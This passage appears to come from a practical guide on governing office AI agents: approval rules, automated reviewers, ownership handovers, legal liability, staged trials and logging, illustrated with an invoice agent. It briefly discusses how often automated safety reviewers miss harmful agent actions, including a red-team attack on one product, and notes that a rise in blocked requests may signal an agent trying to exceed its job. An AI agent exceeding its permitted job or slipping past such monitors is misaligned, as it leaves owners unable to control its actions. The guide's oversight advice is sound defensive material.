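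The rates can also change quickly. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published this comparison. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An owner who wants a rate for invoices can put known errors into her own old invoices and count how many the reviewer catches.

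### How a dot decides whether to ask

OpenAI combines several kinds of review in its dots. Engadget quotes the company as saying that dots begin with "built-in rules for when to act independently and when to ask for approval". Users can then add Custom Rules, which are the dot's action rules. Digital Trends lists three settings for an action:

- allow, so that the dot can do it without asking
- ask, so that the dot waits for the user's approval
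- block, so that the dot can't do it.

For an accounts clerk's personal dot, sensible rules might allow it to draft replies, require approval before it sends one, and block it from posting in company-wide channels. Each rule should name a specific action, because an instruction like "Be careful with suppliers" leaves the dot to decide what counts as careful.

Custom Rules can loosen or tighten a dot's limits on assigned work, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, so approval fatigue is a risk with dots too. A user who tires of confirming every email can change "ask" to "allow", much as programmers allow every Python command. Administrators should ask staff to keep the "ask" setting for messages to outsiders.

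OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check that runs before a dot acts. The published results for Auto-review don't show how reliable this check is, because they come from a different product used for coding. A buyer should ask OpenAI what the check's miss rate is on office tasks and whether it covers actions that the user's Custom Rules already allow.

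Some actions always need the user. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that dots need explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data. Tom's Guide's launch report says instead that dots leave password changes to the user. If a dot only needs consent, it could change a password after one careless click. An administrator can find out which report is right by asking a dot to change the password on a spare account.

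Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet require approval and a fingerprint or other biometric check, but a dot can also make approved purchases with a card saved on a shop's website. Tom's Guide recommends one spending rule for all payment methods.

A team's shared agent can also require approval before actions such as sending an email or creating a calendar entry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. The firm then has to decide who may approve the agent's actions. If any colleague can, the person who asked for a payment might also approve it.

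OpenAI applies the same layered approach to its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. For an office agent, the application's own limits are the layer to set first.

### Review points for the invoice agent

The invoice agent handles 400 invoices a month and takes about ten steps on each, or about 4,000 actions in total. If someone spent 20 seconds approving each action, it would take about 22 hours a month. Most of that time would go on steps like opening an attachment, where a mistake does little harm, and the reviewer would probably stop reading the requests long before the end.

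The firm can instead concentrate on the payment batches and the invoices that don't fit.

| What a person reviews | Number a month | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly payment batch | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Changes of bank details that the agent flags | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Other exceptions, such as a missing order | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| All reviews | 56 | | 220 (3.7 hours) |

Staff also have to approve the draft ledger entries in the accounting system, as they did before the firm had an agent. At 30 seconds each, 400 entries take another 3.3 hours. That brings the total to seven hours, less than a third of the time needed to approve every action.

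The approver is most likely to get approval fatigue when reviewing those 400 entries. He should review about 20 a day instead of leaving them all until the end of the month, and the accounting system should mark any draft that fails one of its calculations. He can then spend a few seconds on a draft that matches its order exactly and several minutes on one that doesn't.

An automated reviewer could check some of the remaining actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions reached Auto-review. At that rate, 288 of 4,000 monthly actions would go to the reviewer. If 1% of those are harmful and the reviewer misses 9.7% of harmful actions, it would let through about one harmful action every 3.6 months.

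The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's real cases, the reviewer would miss a harmful action about every two months, and at the 81% rate from the stress test it would miss more than two a month. The 1% harmful rate is only a guess. If it were 5%, even a reviewer with a 9.7% miss rate would miss a harmful action about every three weeks. The calculation also leaves out the 3,712 actions that never reach the reviewer.

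The firm can accept these misses only because a person must approve each entry and release each payment. If the agent could release payments itself, one miss every 3.6 months would mean three or four harmful actions a year, which might send money to the wrong account.

| Action | Treatment | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and supplier records | No review | Nobody |
| Run commands on its own computer | Automated reviewer, if the product has one | A separate AI model |
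| Create a draft ledger entry | Allow; a person approves the entry before it counts | An approver who didn't write the agent's instructions |
| Update the task record | Sampling, 20 lines a month | A clerk, comparing them with the mailbox |
| Flag an exception | A person decides before the agent continues with that invoice | A clerk in accounts payable |
| Flag different bank details | A person phones the supplier, using the number already on file | A clerk in accounts payable |
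| Prepare the weekly batch | Approval by a person | Head of accounts payable |
| Change bank details or release a payment | Reserved to a person | Staff who already have that authority |

If the firm kept ChatGPT's default of asking before every write, the team would have to approve each invoice once in ChatGPT and again in the accounting system. The administrator should allow the agent to create drafts without asking and keep the default for everything else.

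If nobody answers a question about an invoice, the agent should treat the invoice as unapproved, leave it out of the batch and list it as open. The clerks should aim to answer by Wednesday afternoon, so that an invoice with a simple problem can still go into Thursday's batch. The head of accounts payable should start with all of the reviews, and can reduce their number later if a trial supports it.

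## Assigning ownership of ongoing work

Every review point for the invoice agent depends on a particular person being available. If the head of accounts payable leaves, the agent will still start work whenever an invoice arrives, but its questions may go unanswered. The firm has to decide who owns the agent's work and how to transfer that ownership.

### Four meanings of ownership

An agent's "owner" can mean the person who answers for its results, the person who controls its settings and access, whoever holds its files and unfinished tasks, or whoever has legal rights in what it produces. For the invoice agent, these are different people.

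| Question | Answer for the invoice agent | What can go wrong if nobody settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the results? | The head of accounts payable | A supplier complains about a late payment, and nobody looks for the cause |
| Who controls settings and access? | The IT administrator, at her request | The agent keeps rights it no longer needs |
| Who holds the files and unfinished tasks? | The accounts payable team, through its team task | Open questions disappear with one employee's account |
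| Who has legal rights in the output? | The firm, where such rights exist | The firm licenses material that anybody may copy |

Files can easily end up with the wrong owner. OpenAI says that files staff upload to a shared folder in ChatGPT's Library belong to the folder's owner, and that anyone who loses access to the folder also loses the files they put there. If a clerk created the folder for the agent's weekly reports, she would control records that her manager is responsible for.

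Vendors also use the word "owner" in different ways. In Microsoft's Entra, an owner is a technical administrator. A sponsor is accountable for an agent's purpose, lifecycle and access reviews, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent but makes owners optional. The head of accounts payable should therefore be the invoice agent's sponsor in Entra. Making her its owner would let her change technical settings she has no reason to touch.

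### What each person has to do

| Role | Person | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Keep the job definition current; see that someone answers the agent's questions; check results; decide which rights the job needs; renew or end the job |
| Deputy | Finance manager | Do all of this when the owner is away; start the handover if she leaves |
| Administrator | IT administrator | Set up the agent's account, connectors and computer; keep the logs; revoke access |
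| Approvers | Staff who approve ledger entries or release payments | Check each item against the evidence; refuse it if evidence is missing; tell the owner about repeated errors |

The owner and the administrator should be different people. An owner whose agent keeps getting stuck will be tempted to widen its access, and an administrator usually can't tell whether a team needs a particular access right. If the owner has to request the change and the administrator has to make it, at least two people will have considered it.

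Microsoft builds a similar division into Entra. A sponsor can disable or soft-delete an agent but has to ask a technical owner or an administrator to re-enable or restore it, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. This would work well for the invoice agent, because the head of accounts payable could stop it on a suspicion, but restarting it would take a second person.

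A deputy needs working access before he has to use it. In *Workspace owner deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an organisation reported losing the account that administered its ChatGPT workspace. Staff could still use ChatGPT, but nobody could manage permissions or transfer ownership. The organisation had opened support cases and proved that it controlled its web domain, but still had no access. This is a single unverified report, but a second workspace owner would have prevented the problem. The finance manager should also handle one Thursday batch every couple of months, so that he finds out early if he lacks a permission.

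### Why a team name is not enough

A team listed as the agent's owner, such as accounts payable, remains the owner when someone resigns, but its members can leave the agent's questions to one another. The administrator also can't tell from a team name whose request to follow when two members disagree about the agent's access.

Groups still help ensure that someone can manage an agent after a colleague leaves. Microsoft lets some types of group act as an agent's sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's rights. These types include dynamic groups, whose membership Entra updates from staff records. If one of four members leaves, the other three can still disable the agent. But each can do so without consulting the others, and none has a particular duty to review the agent.

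As a team task in ChatGPT, the invoice agent's job can likewise continue after any one employee leaves, but the firm still has to decide who will renew it on 31 March. The firm should name one person as owner and another as deputy, and give the team the access it needs to continue the work.

### What happens by default when somebody leaves

An orphaned agent is one that still runs or holds access after its owner has left or stopped attending to it. Vendors differ in how much they do to prevent this.

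#### ChatGPT

When an administrator removes a member from a ChatGPT workspace, the member loses access immediately. The member's projects and custom GPTs (saved versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions) pass to a workspace owner, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. Conversations and files don't transfer, and the new owner can't see them. A Business workspace keeps them indefinitely, while an Enterprise workspace may delete them after a set period. A member who rejoins before they are deleted gets them back.

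OpenAI wrote those rules before it launched dots, and the part about GPTs is becoming less relevant because OpenAI planned to retire custom GPTs in most affected Enterprise workspaces on 11 December 2026. Engadget reported that each eligible user got one primary dot at launch, so a dot is tied to one person much more closely than a project is. Until OpenAI confirms that a firm can transfer a dot, the firm should assume that it can't hand over a departing employee's dot, and should keep team work out of personal dots.

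Workspace agents are easier to continue if the builder has shared them. According to OpenAI, a builder can keep an agent private, share it by link or publish it to the organisation's directory. Administrators can unpublish or delete a workspace agent, and larger customers can use OpenAI's compliance interface to retrieve its full configuration and a record of every change and run. OpenAI says agents in Slack generally use a shared connection or one the builder set up, because Slack can't stop a run to ask each user to sign in. An agent that depends on the builder's own account may fail when the firm closes that account, even though the agent still exists.

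#### Microsoft

Microsoft's descriptions of what happens when a sponsor leaves are not fully consistent. *Manage agent identities in your organization* says that Entra automatically reassigns sponsorship to the person's manager. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, without workflows, this transfer happens silently. A manager could become responsible for an agent without knowing it. Yet Microsoft also lists the transfer as a task that an administrator can add to a workflow for departing staff, along with emails to the manager and any cosponsors. The software company Simform concludes that sponsorship transfers only if somebody has set up that task.

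Semperis, a company that sells identity security, says that an agent can become unmanaged when the firm deletes its sponsor's account. If the firm only disables the account, the agent still appears to have a sponsor, and Entra's overview page doesn't count it as unmanaged. Firms often disable a former employee's account for some weeks before deleting it, so an administrator who relies on the overview page could miss an agent during that period.

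To find out whether their firm's agents get a new sponsor when the current sponsor's account is disabled or deleted, an administrator can make a test employee the sponsor of a harmless agent, disable the employee's account and check the agent's sponsor a few days later. The administrator can then repeat the test with the account deleted.

Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced that administrators would be able to find and review Copilot agents whose creators had left, and block or delete them. Microsoft planned to let administrators assign new owners from October 2025.

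#### Other products

ClickHouse, a data company, includes shared agents in its product. Removing a user's role there leaves the user's agents, prompts and skills in place. ClickHouse advises transferring ownership before ending the person's access completely. It also warns that deleting a shared agent cuts off everyone who uses it. They can still read their saved conversations but can't continue them. An administrator who deletes a former employee's agents could therefore interrupt colleagues' work.

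What happens to a departed employee's files depends on the application that holds them. A document in Coda, an online workspace, becomes read-only seven days after the firm deactivates its owner's account. An agent that updates a tracker in that document would work for a week and then fail, and by then people may not connect the failure with the owner's departure. In Slack, administrators can transfer a deactivated member's shared documents and lists, as Slack's *Reassign canvas ownership* describes, but somebody has to choose the new owner.

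| Product | Documented result when a person leaves | What the firm should do first |
|---|---|---|
| Personal dot | No confirmed way to transfer it | Move team work into a team task |
| ChatGPT project | Passes to a workspace owner without the member's conversations and files | Copy the files that colleagues need |
| Workspace agent | Administrators can unpublish or delete it | Replace any connection that uses the builder's account |
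| Agent in Entra | The sponsor's manager takes over, automatically or through a workflow | Name a cosponsor and test the transfer |
| Copilot agent | Administrators can find it, and block or delete it | Assign a new owner |
| ClickHouse agent | Stays in place after the user loses her role | Transfer ownership |
| Coda document | Becomes read-only after seven days | Give it a new owner |

### Handing over an agent

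The same handover works for a resignation, a promotion or a move to another department. It is easier to overlook after a move because the employee's account stays active, and her agent may keep using it for a job she no longer does.

1. The owner and the administrator list everything the agent depends on, using the table below.
2. The administrator pauses every trigger. New work waits in the mailbox or queue.
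3. They transfer each item to the new owner, or recreate it if the product doesn't support a transfer.
4. The administrator revokes the former owner's access and any token that depended on it.
5. The new owner runs one test case, checks the log and restarts the triggers.

| What to list | Where to look | How to move it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing tasks | Schedules, event triggers, Slack channels, and other software that can start the agent | Transfer each one, or recreate it and delete the original |
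| Connectors | The agent product, and each application's list of approved apps | Connect them through an account that will remain |
| Tokens | The account that approved each connector | Test the replacement, then revoke the old token |
| Files | The agent's computer, shared folders and the former owner's own folders | Copy what the job needs to a folder that will remain |
| Memory | Saved memories and corrections in past conversations | Write the useful ones into the job definition |
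| Promises to outsiders | Sent mail, calendars and the task record | The new owner confirms, changes or withdraws each one |

If the administrator transferred items while the agent was running, the agent might read invoices under the old rules and prepare payments under the new ones. If he revoked the old token before testing its replacement, he might lose access to files that the job still needs. But when the firm has dismissed someone or suspects misuse, he should revoke access first and accept the interruption.

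When an agent changes owners, its memory often doesn't transfer. For workspace agents, OpenAI keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack. A new owner who opens the agent in ChatGPT starts without the corrections her predecessor made there, while the agent in the team's Slack channel may still have the corrections made in that channel. The same agent could then treat a supplier differently in the two places. Writing the corrections into the agent's instructions would make them available in both.

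When an agent changes owners, the promises it has made are the easiest thing to forget because no settings page lists them. Suppose an agent that handles customer email has promised someone a replacement part by Friday. The promise still stands if the agent is shut down, and the customer has no reason to know that the agent's owner has left. The new owner should read at least the last month of sent messages to find promises like this.

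If an event-triggered task doesn't respond after the restart, OpenAI suggests checking for a paused task, a pending approval or a disconnected application account. The approval may be waiting for the former owner.

The firm's staff systems can also remove an employee's access before anyone has planned the handover. Many companies use SCIM, a standard for copying changes in the staff directory to other applications. OpenAI directs administrators to remove SCIM-managed ChatGPT members through the directory, so an employee may lose ChatGPT as soon as human resources closes her account. An administrator can also carry out routine offboarding in a conversation with ChatGPT, using the plugin described in OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026). Both methods save time, but they make it easy to remove someone before transferring her agents. Human resources should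 add a question about agents to its leaving checklist and ask it on the day the employee gives notice.

### Who is responsible for what the agent says and agrees

Naming the head of accounts payable as owner makes her the person inside the firm who has to deal with a mistake. The firm's responsibility to outsiders doesn't pass to her or to the agent.

The best-known case predates persistent agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's website chatbot, which had told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though another page on the site gave the correct policy. It awarded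 damages of about C$650. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it harder for a firm to avoid liability by blaming its software.

#### Contracts in the United States

American law has recognised contracts made by software for more than 25 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an electronic agent as an automated means of starting an action or responding to records without a person's review. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or the resulting terms. A firm therefore can't escape an order merely because no employee knew its agent had placed it.

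Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Attribution is simple when a firm programs its system to reorder paper at a fixed price, but harder when a language model offers a supplier terms that the model's instructions prohibit. The supplier can argue that the firm chose the agent, gave it an email account and let it negotiate. The firm can answer that the supplier knew, or should have known, that the offer was a mistake. The statutes were written for more predictable software and don't settle that dispute.

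An internal job definition probably won't help the firm much if a supplier never saw it. Not letting the agent send mail is safer, because it then can't make the supplier an offer. If the job requires negotiation, the agent's messages can state that an agreement takes effect only when a named employee confirms it.

The uniform act also protects people who deal with a firm's agent. An individual who makes an error may be able to undo the transaction if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it, she reports it promptly, and she doesn't keep the benefit. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 could use this rule, but the firm can't use it to undo its own agent's mistake.

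#### Newer rulings and other countries

Courts still look for the person or company behind the software, and they sometimes look beyond the user. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against the vendor of a screening system, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling came early in the case and didn't decide whether anyone had discriminated. It suggests that a vendor may share responsibility with the employer rather than take it over. In its August ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant, the Ninth Circuit treated the assistant as a tool of the customer who used it.

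In 2024, the regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information service responsible for a false notice that its software had automatically published about a company. The service had chosen to use the software, so the absence of a human decision was no defence.

The European Union has no single rule on when an AI agent's promise forms a contract, so the answer depends on national law. The United Nations' trade-law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024. It generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them, but it has no force in a country until that country enacts it. A firm that lets agents make agreements across borders should therefore state in its contracts which law applies and who can confirm an order.

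#### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on deployers, organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, evaluate employees or assess individuals' creditworthiness. Matching supplier invoices isn't on the Act's high-risk list, but if human resources used the same product to rank candidates, the firm would need to assess that use separately.

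Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so listing only a team as the owner wouldn't be enough. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell affected workers before it uses the system in their workplace. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must suspend it and inform the provider.

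These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The act can also apply to an organisation outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

### Who owns what the agent produces

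A vendor's contract settles only the rights between the vendor and its customer. OpenAI told business customers in a 2023 version of *Enterprise privacy* that they owned their inputs and outputs "where allowed by law". That stops OpenAI from claiming ownership of a customer's report, but it doesn't give the customer copyright in text that the law doesn't protect. A competitor that lawfully obtains unprotected text may be free to copy it.

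Countries disagree about when such protection exists.

| Country | Position on AI-produced work |
|---|---|
| United States | Copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control, but it protects a person's own writing, selection and changes |
| United Kingdom | A 1988 law treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. The government has consulted on removing this protection |
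| China | In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image because the user's choices had shaped it |

The federal appeals court in Washington supported the American position in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), when it refused copyright for an image whose applicant had named an AI system as its only author. The court didn't decide how much human involvement would have been enough.

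Copyright doesn't matter much for the invoice agent, because amounts and order numbers are facts and the firm has no plan to publish them. Confidentiality is far more important for that work. Copyright matters more for an agent that writes a training course the firm wants to sell. The owner of that job should keep the drafts and a record of what staff wrote or changed, because the firm's copyright claim in the United States may depend on it.

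### When the invoice agent's owner resigns midweek

On Wednesday 13 January, the head of accounts payable resigns with immediate effect. Human resources disables her account at nine the next morning, when the invoice agent has added 52 of the 96 payments to the weekly batch.

The agent keeps running because it has its own account. If it had used hers, it might have failed at the 53rd payment and left a batch that looked complete to anyone who didn't know how many payments to expect. Instead, it will finish the batch and leave it as a draft, but nobody who knows about the job is waiting to approve it.

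1. The finance manager, as deputy, asks the administrator to pause the agent. The pause takes effect with the batch still at 52 payments. New invoices collect in the mailbox.
2. The administrator saves the task record, the instructions and the logs. He finds that the former owner also managed the team in ChatGPT, so he gives that role to the finance manager. He then confirms that the shared connections use the agent's account and still work.
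3. A clerk deletes the unfinished batch, which the agent has no right to do itself. If somebody approved the 52 payments and the agent then prepared all 96 again, the firm might pay 52 invoices twice.
4. The finance manager reads the open questions. Four invoices have one, and the clerks know that his predecessor had promised one of those suppliers payment this week. He phones the supplier, using the number on file, and agrees on a date.
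5. He reviews the exceptions that she had approved for particular suppliers. He renews two and removes a third that nobody can explain.
6. The administrator ends her remaining sessions, removes her right to instruct the agent and approve batches, and checks whether a personal dot of hers still has a connection to company mail. He replaces any shared credentials she knew.
7. The finance manager tests the agent on one old invoice in the test copy of the accounting system. The administrator restarts it, and it searches the mailbox for anything it missed before it prepares a new batch.

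The new batch contains 97 payments because an invoice that arrived during the pause also matched its order. The finance manager compares the list and total with the accounting system, approves the batch and passes it to a colleague who releases payments. If they miss the bank's deadline, staff can pay the most urgent suppliers by hand and leave the rest until Friday.

The finance manager becomes the owner, and the firm needs a new deputy the same day. When it hires another head of accounts payable, he can hand over the job using the same list, with more time to do it. If it hasn't found anyone by 31 March, he has to decide whether to renew the job in his own name or let it end.

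## Running a trial, monitoring the agent and stopping it

The invoice agent now has narrow rights, review points and an owner, but nobody at the firm knows how often it gets an invoice wrong. Benchmarks can't measure its error rate on invoices from this firm's suppliers. The firm has to run a trial on its own invoices and expand the agent's rights only as the results justify it.

### Four stages

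In the reading stage, the agent's account can open invoices and orders but can't write to the accounting system. The agent lists its proposed matches in the task results, while a clerk processes the same invoices as usual without looking at that list. The agent's mistakes don't affect the ledger because nobody uses its matches. The owner can save time by starting with old invoices, for which she already has the correct matches.

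In the drafting stage, the administrator adds the right to create drafts, and a clerk checks every draft in full against the invoice and the order. This stage can reveal faults that don't appear when the agent only reads, such as duplicate drafts after a lost connection. It also suits personal agents. Tom's Guide recommends letting a dot prepare email replies but not send them.

Acting with approval is the arrangement described in the section on reviews, and the agent now also prepares the weekly payment batch.

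An agent should act alone only in a limited class of cases. For the invoice agent, these could be invoices under $500 from suppliers the firm has paid for at least a year. The accounting system would post the agent's draft entry for such an invoice if the draft passed every calculation. The agent still wouldn't have the right to approve entries, and people would continue to release the payments.

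| Stage | Before it starts | Move on when | Go back a stage when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The job definition is final, the account can only read, and the administrator has rehearsed a shutdown | The agent has matched 400 invoices with at most 4 errors, and flagged all 60 test invoices with changed bank details | There is no earlier stage; stop the trial if the agent opens anything outside its inputs |
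| Drafting | The administrator has tested that the accounting system refuses payments and changes of bank details | Staff have corrected at most 2 of 400 drafts and found no duplicates | Staff correct more than 4 drafts in a month |
| Acting with approval | An approver and a deputy are available every week | The agent has handled 1,200 invoices with at most 2 corrections a month, and the approver has caught the errors planted to test him | The agent misses a change of bank details, or the model, a connector or the job changes |
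| Acting alone | The posting rule works in the test copy of the accounting system | The owner renews the job at its end date | A monthly sample of 20 entries contains an error |

These thresholds are examples, and the owner should set her own before each stage begins, because a team that has spent two months on a trial will be tempted to excuse the fifth error. An attempt to do something the job excludes is more serious than a wrong amount and should stop the agent until somebody knows why it happened.

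Not every agent needs to reach the last stage. If 150 invoices a month met the rule for posting without approval, the approver would save 30 seconds on each, or about 75 minutes a month. At $45 an hour, that is worth about $56, so the firm could reasonably keep the approvals.

### What a clean month proves

Suppose the agent handles 400 invoices and a careful check finds no errors. If its true error rate is *p* and the invoices are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^400, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. An agent with a higher error rate would make no errors in 400 invoices less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.75%. After *n* cases with no errors, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

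An error rate of 0.75% would mean 3 wrong invoices a month. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the firm would need seven and a half months to collect 3,000 clean cases. A clean month can also be luck, since an agent that gets one invoice in 400 wrong has a 37% chance of making no errors in a month.

If the check does find errors, the bound rises.

| Errors found in 400 invoices | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong invoices a month at that rate |
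|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 3 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 5 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 6 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 9 |

These bounds are too low if errors cluster. Suppose the 400 invoices use 120 layouts, and the agent reads each layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The trial then contains only 120 independent tests, so up to 2.5% of layouts could still cause errors after a clean month. Missed errors also raise the bound. If the clerk notices only 80% of errors, the bound after a clean month is 0.94% instead of 0.75%.

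Rare cases are harder to test because an ordinary month contains so few. The firm receives about 12 invoices a month with bank details that differ from those on file. If the agent flags all 12, it could still miss up to 22% of such invoices in the long run. (The 3/*n* rule is too rough for so few cases, so this figure comes from the full formula.) In an afternoon, the owner can make 60 test invoices with altered bank details and run them in the test copy of the accounting system. If the agent flags all 60, that upper limit falls to about 5%, which is still too high to let the agent handle bank details by itself.

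A trial can therefore expose a poor agent quickly, but it can't show in a reasonable time that an agent almost never fails. To prevent mistakes that would be unacceptable even once, the firm has to rely on the limits in the applications. The accounting system's checks can catch many of the less serious mistakes.

### When the trial result expires

The 3,000 clean cases would have to come from an agent that stayed the same for seven and a half months, and vendors rarely go that long without changing their products. Between 29 September and 26 October, OpenAI began adding two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, to ChatGPT Work and Codex. On 16 October it retired the connectors that administrators had used to sync copies of company files, and directed firms to apps that read the files live.

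A new model may make mistakes that the old one didn't, so the old results are weak evidence about it. A connector update can add operations that the administrator never tested, and a wider job brings in cases that the trial didn't include. For example, 400 clean invoices would be almost no evidence of how the agent would handle credit notes.

Administrators can control the timing of some changes. For example, OpenAI requires Enterprise administrators to enable GPT-6.1 Sol before staff can use it. Other updates arrive with less warning. Imported plugin marketplaces, which supply an organisation with plugins, sync daily by default, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Enterprise Admin Checklist* (2026).

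The firm doesn't have to repeat the whole trial after each change. It can keep the 400 old invoices and their correct answers as a test set, run the old and new models on them, and ask a clerk to check only the invoices on which the models disagree. This should cost no more than the $200 the firm allows for running the agent for a month. The agent can then return to the drafting stage for two weeks, or about 200 live invoices, which lowers the bound to 1.5% if the agent makes no errors on them.

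Web security teams have a similar routine. Cloudflare's *Deploy content security rules in production* advises customers to run a new rule for at least seven days in a mode that only logs what it would affect, change one rule at a time, and write down how to reverse each change beforehand. Changing one thing at a time also makes sense for agents, because if an agent gets a new model and a new connector in the same week, its owner can't tell which caused a new error. But seven days may be too short for the invoice agent, which handles about 100 invoices a week. A week with no errors would still leave an upper bound of 3% on its error rate.

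### What to log and what to measure

A useful log lets someone trace how the agent handled an invoice, from the instruction to the result. The invented example below is for an invoice that arrived overnight.

| What to log | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Job definition, version 4, last edited by the head of accounts payable |
| Triggering event | Email received at 2.04 a.m., with its message number |
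| Action | Create a draft entry for $1,900 against a specific order |
| Account | The invoice agent's own account, through the accounting connector |
| Approval | The approver's name, the time and the amount he approved |
| Result | Draft saved, with its number, or the error message |

The log should also include the model's name and version. The owner needs these to connect a rise in errors with a model update. Most of these entries come from different systems, so each one should include the invoice number.

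OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, about the company's coding agent, argues that security teams need to see both what agents are doing and why. The accounting system's log can show what the agent did, but only the agent product's log is likely to include the instruction and the model's explanation. The agent shouldn't be able to edit either log. The agent writes the task record itself, so that record isn't independent evidence of what it did.

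The owner can judge the trial from five measures, ideally with a month of figures from before the agent started.

| Measure | How to count it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Drafts that staff had to change | A fall may show improvement, or an approver who has stopped reading |
| Refusals | Proposals that people reject, and requests that an application blocks | A rise in blocked requests suggests that the agent is trying to go beyond its job |
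| Exceptions | Invoices on which the agent stopped and asked | A sudden fall may mean that it is forcing doubtful matches |
| Reviewer time | Minutes spent on questions, drafts and batches | A rise can cancel the time that the agent saves |
| Cost per completed case | Running charges plus the cost of staff time, divided by the invoices that meet the test of completion | A rise may come from retries or a price change |

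No single measure is enough to judge the agent. If its questions fell from 52 a month to 10 and corrections stayed low, it might have learned the suppliers' habits, or it might be matching invoices to the wrong orders while the approver accepts the results. Planting a few errors would help the owner tell which.

### What administrators can see and export

Some vendors don't supply these records, so before buying, a firm should ask for a sample export and look for one test action in it.

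Enterprise customers can export ChatGPT records as log files that nobody can alter, and the records are available within minutes, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. Since December 2025, the logs have included administrator changes, sign-ins and Codex use. Staff can now hide a chat from their ordinary history by locking it, but OpenAI says the message logs still include it.

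Those log types predate dots. OpenAI's list of what administrators can manage for dots doesn't include a record of each action. An administrator can check whether the export records a dot's actions by asking it to create a harmless draft, then looking for that action in the export.

Spending records are more detailed. CNA's *OpenAI introduces enhanced usage analytics, AI spending controls for ChatGPT Enterprise* reports that administrators can see how many credits each user, product and model uses and can set limits for groups or individuals. A sudden increase in spending could reveal an agent that keeps retrying a failed task, but it wouldn't reveal one that cheaply drafts wrong entries.

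Anthropic added several controls for Claude Enterprise in November. Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026) describes a security page that compares an organisation's settings with the ones Anthropic recommends. The page covers chats, Claude Code and the Cowork agent, but not settings applied through a firm's device-management system, so an owner has to check those by hand. A separate feature lets project editors tag spending, which would help a firm calculate the cost per case. None of these controls would help a firm supervise Duet, which the Enterprise plan doesn't include.

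| Product | What an administrator can see | What to check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Credit use by person, product and model; ChatGPT's exported logs | Whether the export contains each action by a dot |
| Workspace agents in ChatGPT | The full configuration and a record of every change and run | Whether the firm's plan includes the compliance interface |
| Claude Enterprise | Security settings compared with Anthropic's recommendations; spending by project | Settings that the page can't read |
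| Microsoft's agents | The agent's identity and sponsor in Entra; Copilot agents whose creators have left | Whether the application's log names the agent for each action |

### Whether the agent is worth its cost

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

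The survey doesn't show that agents are unprofitable. Profits may take longer than a year to appear, and the share of firms reporting an effect could stay flat while gains grew at firms that already had some. But companies reported their own results, and "any effect" could be very small. McKinsey's figure for agents comes from firms that are far larger than one with 120 staff and have quite different costs and systems.

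Vendors report larger gains from their own use. OpenAI says workflows built with ChatGPT Work and Codex resolved about 45% of its IT department's support tickets. It doesn't give an error rate or say how many tickets employees later reopened. IT tickets include many routine requests, and OpenAI's staff know the product unusually well.

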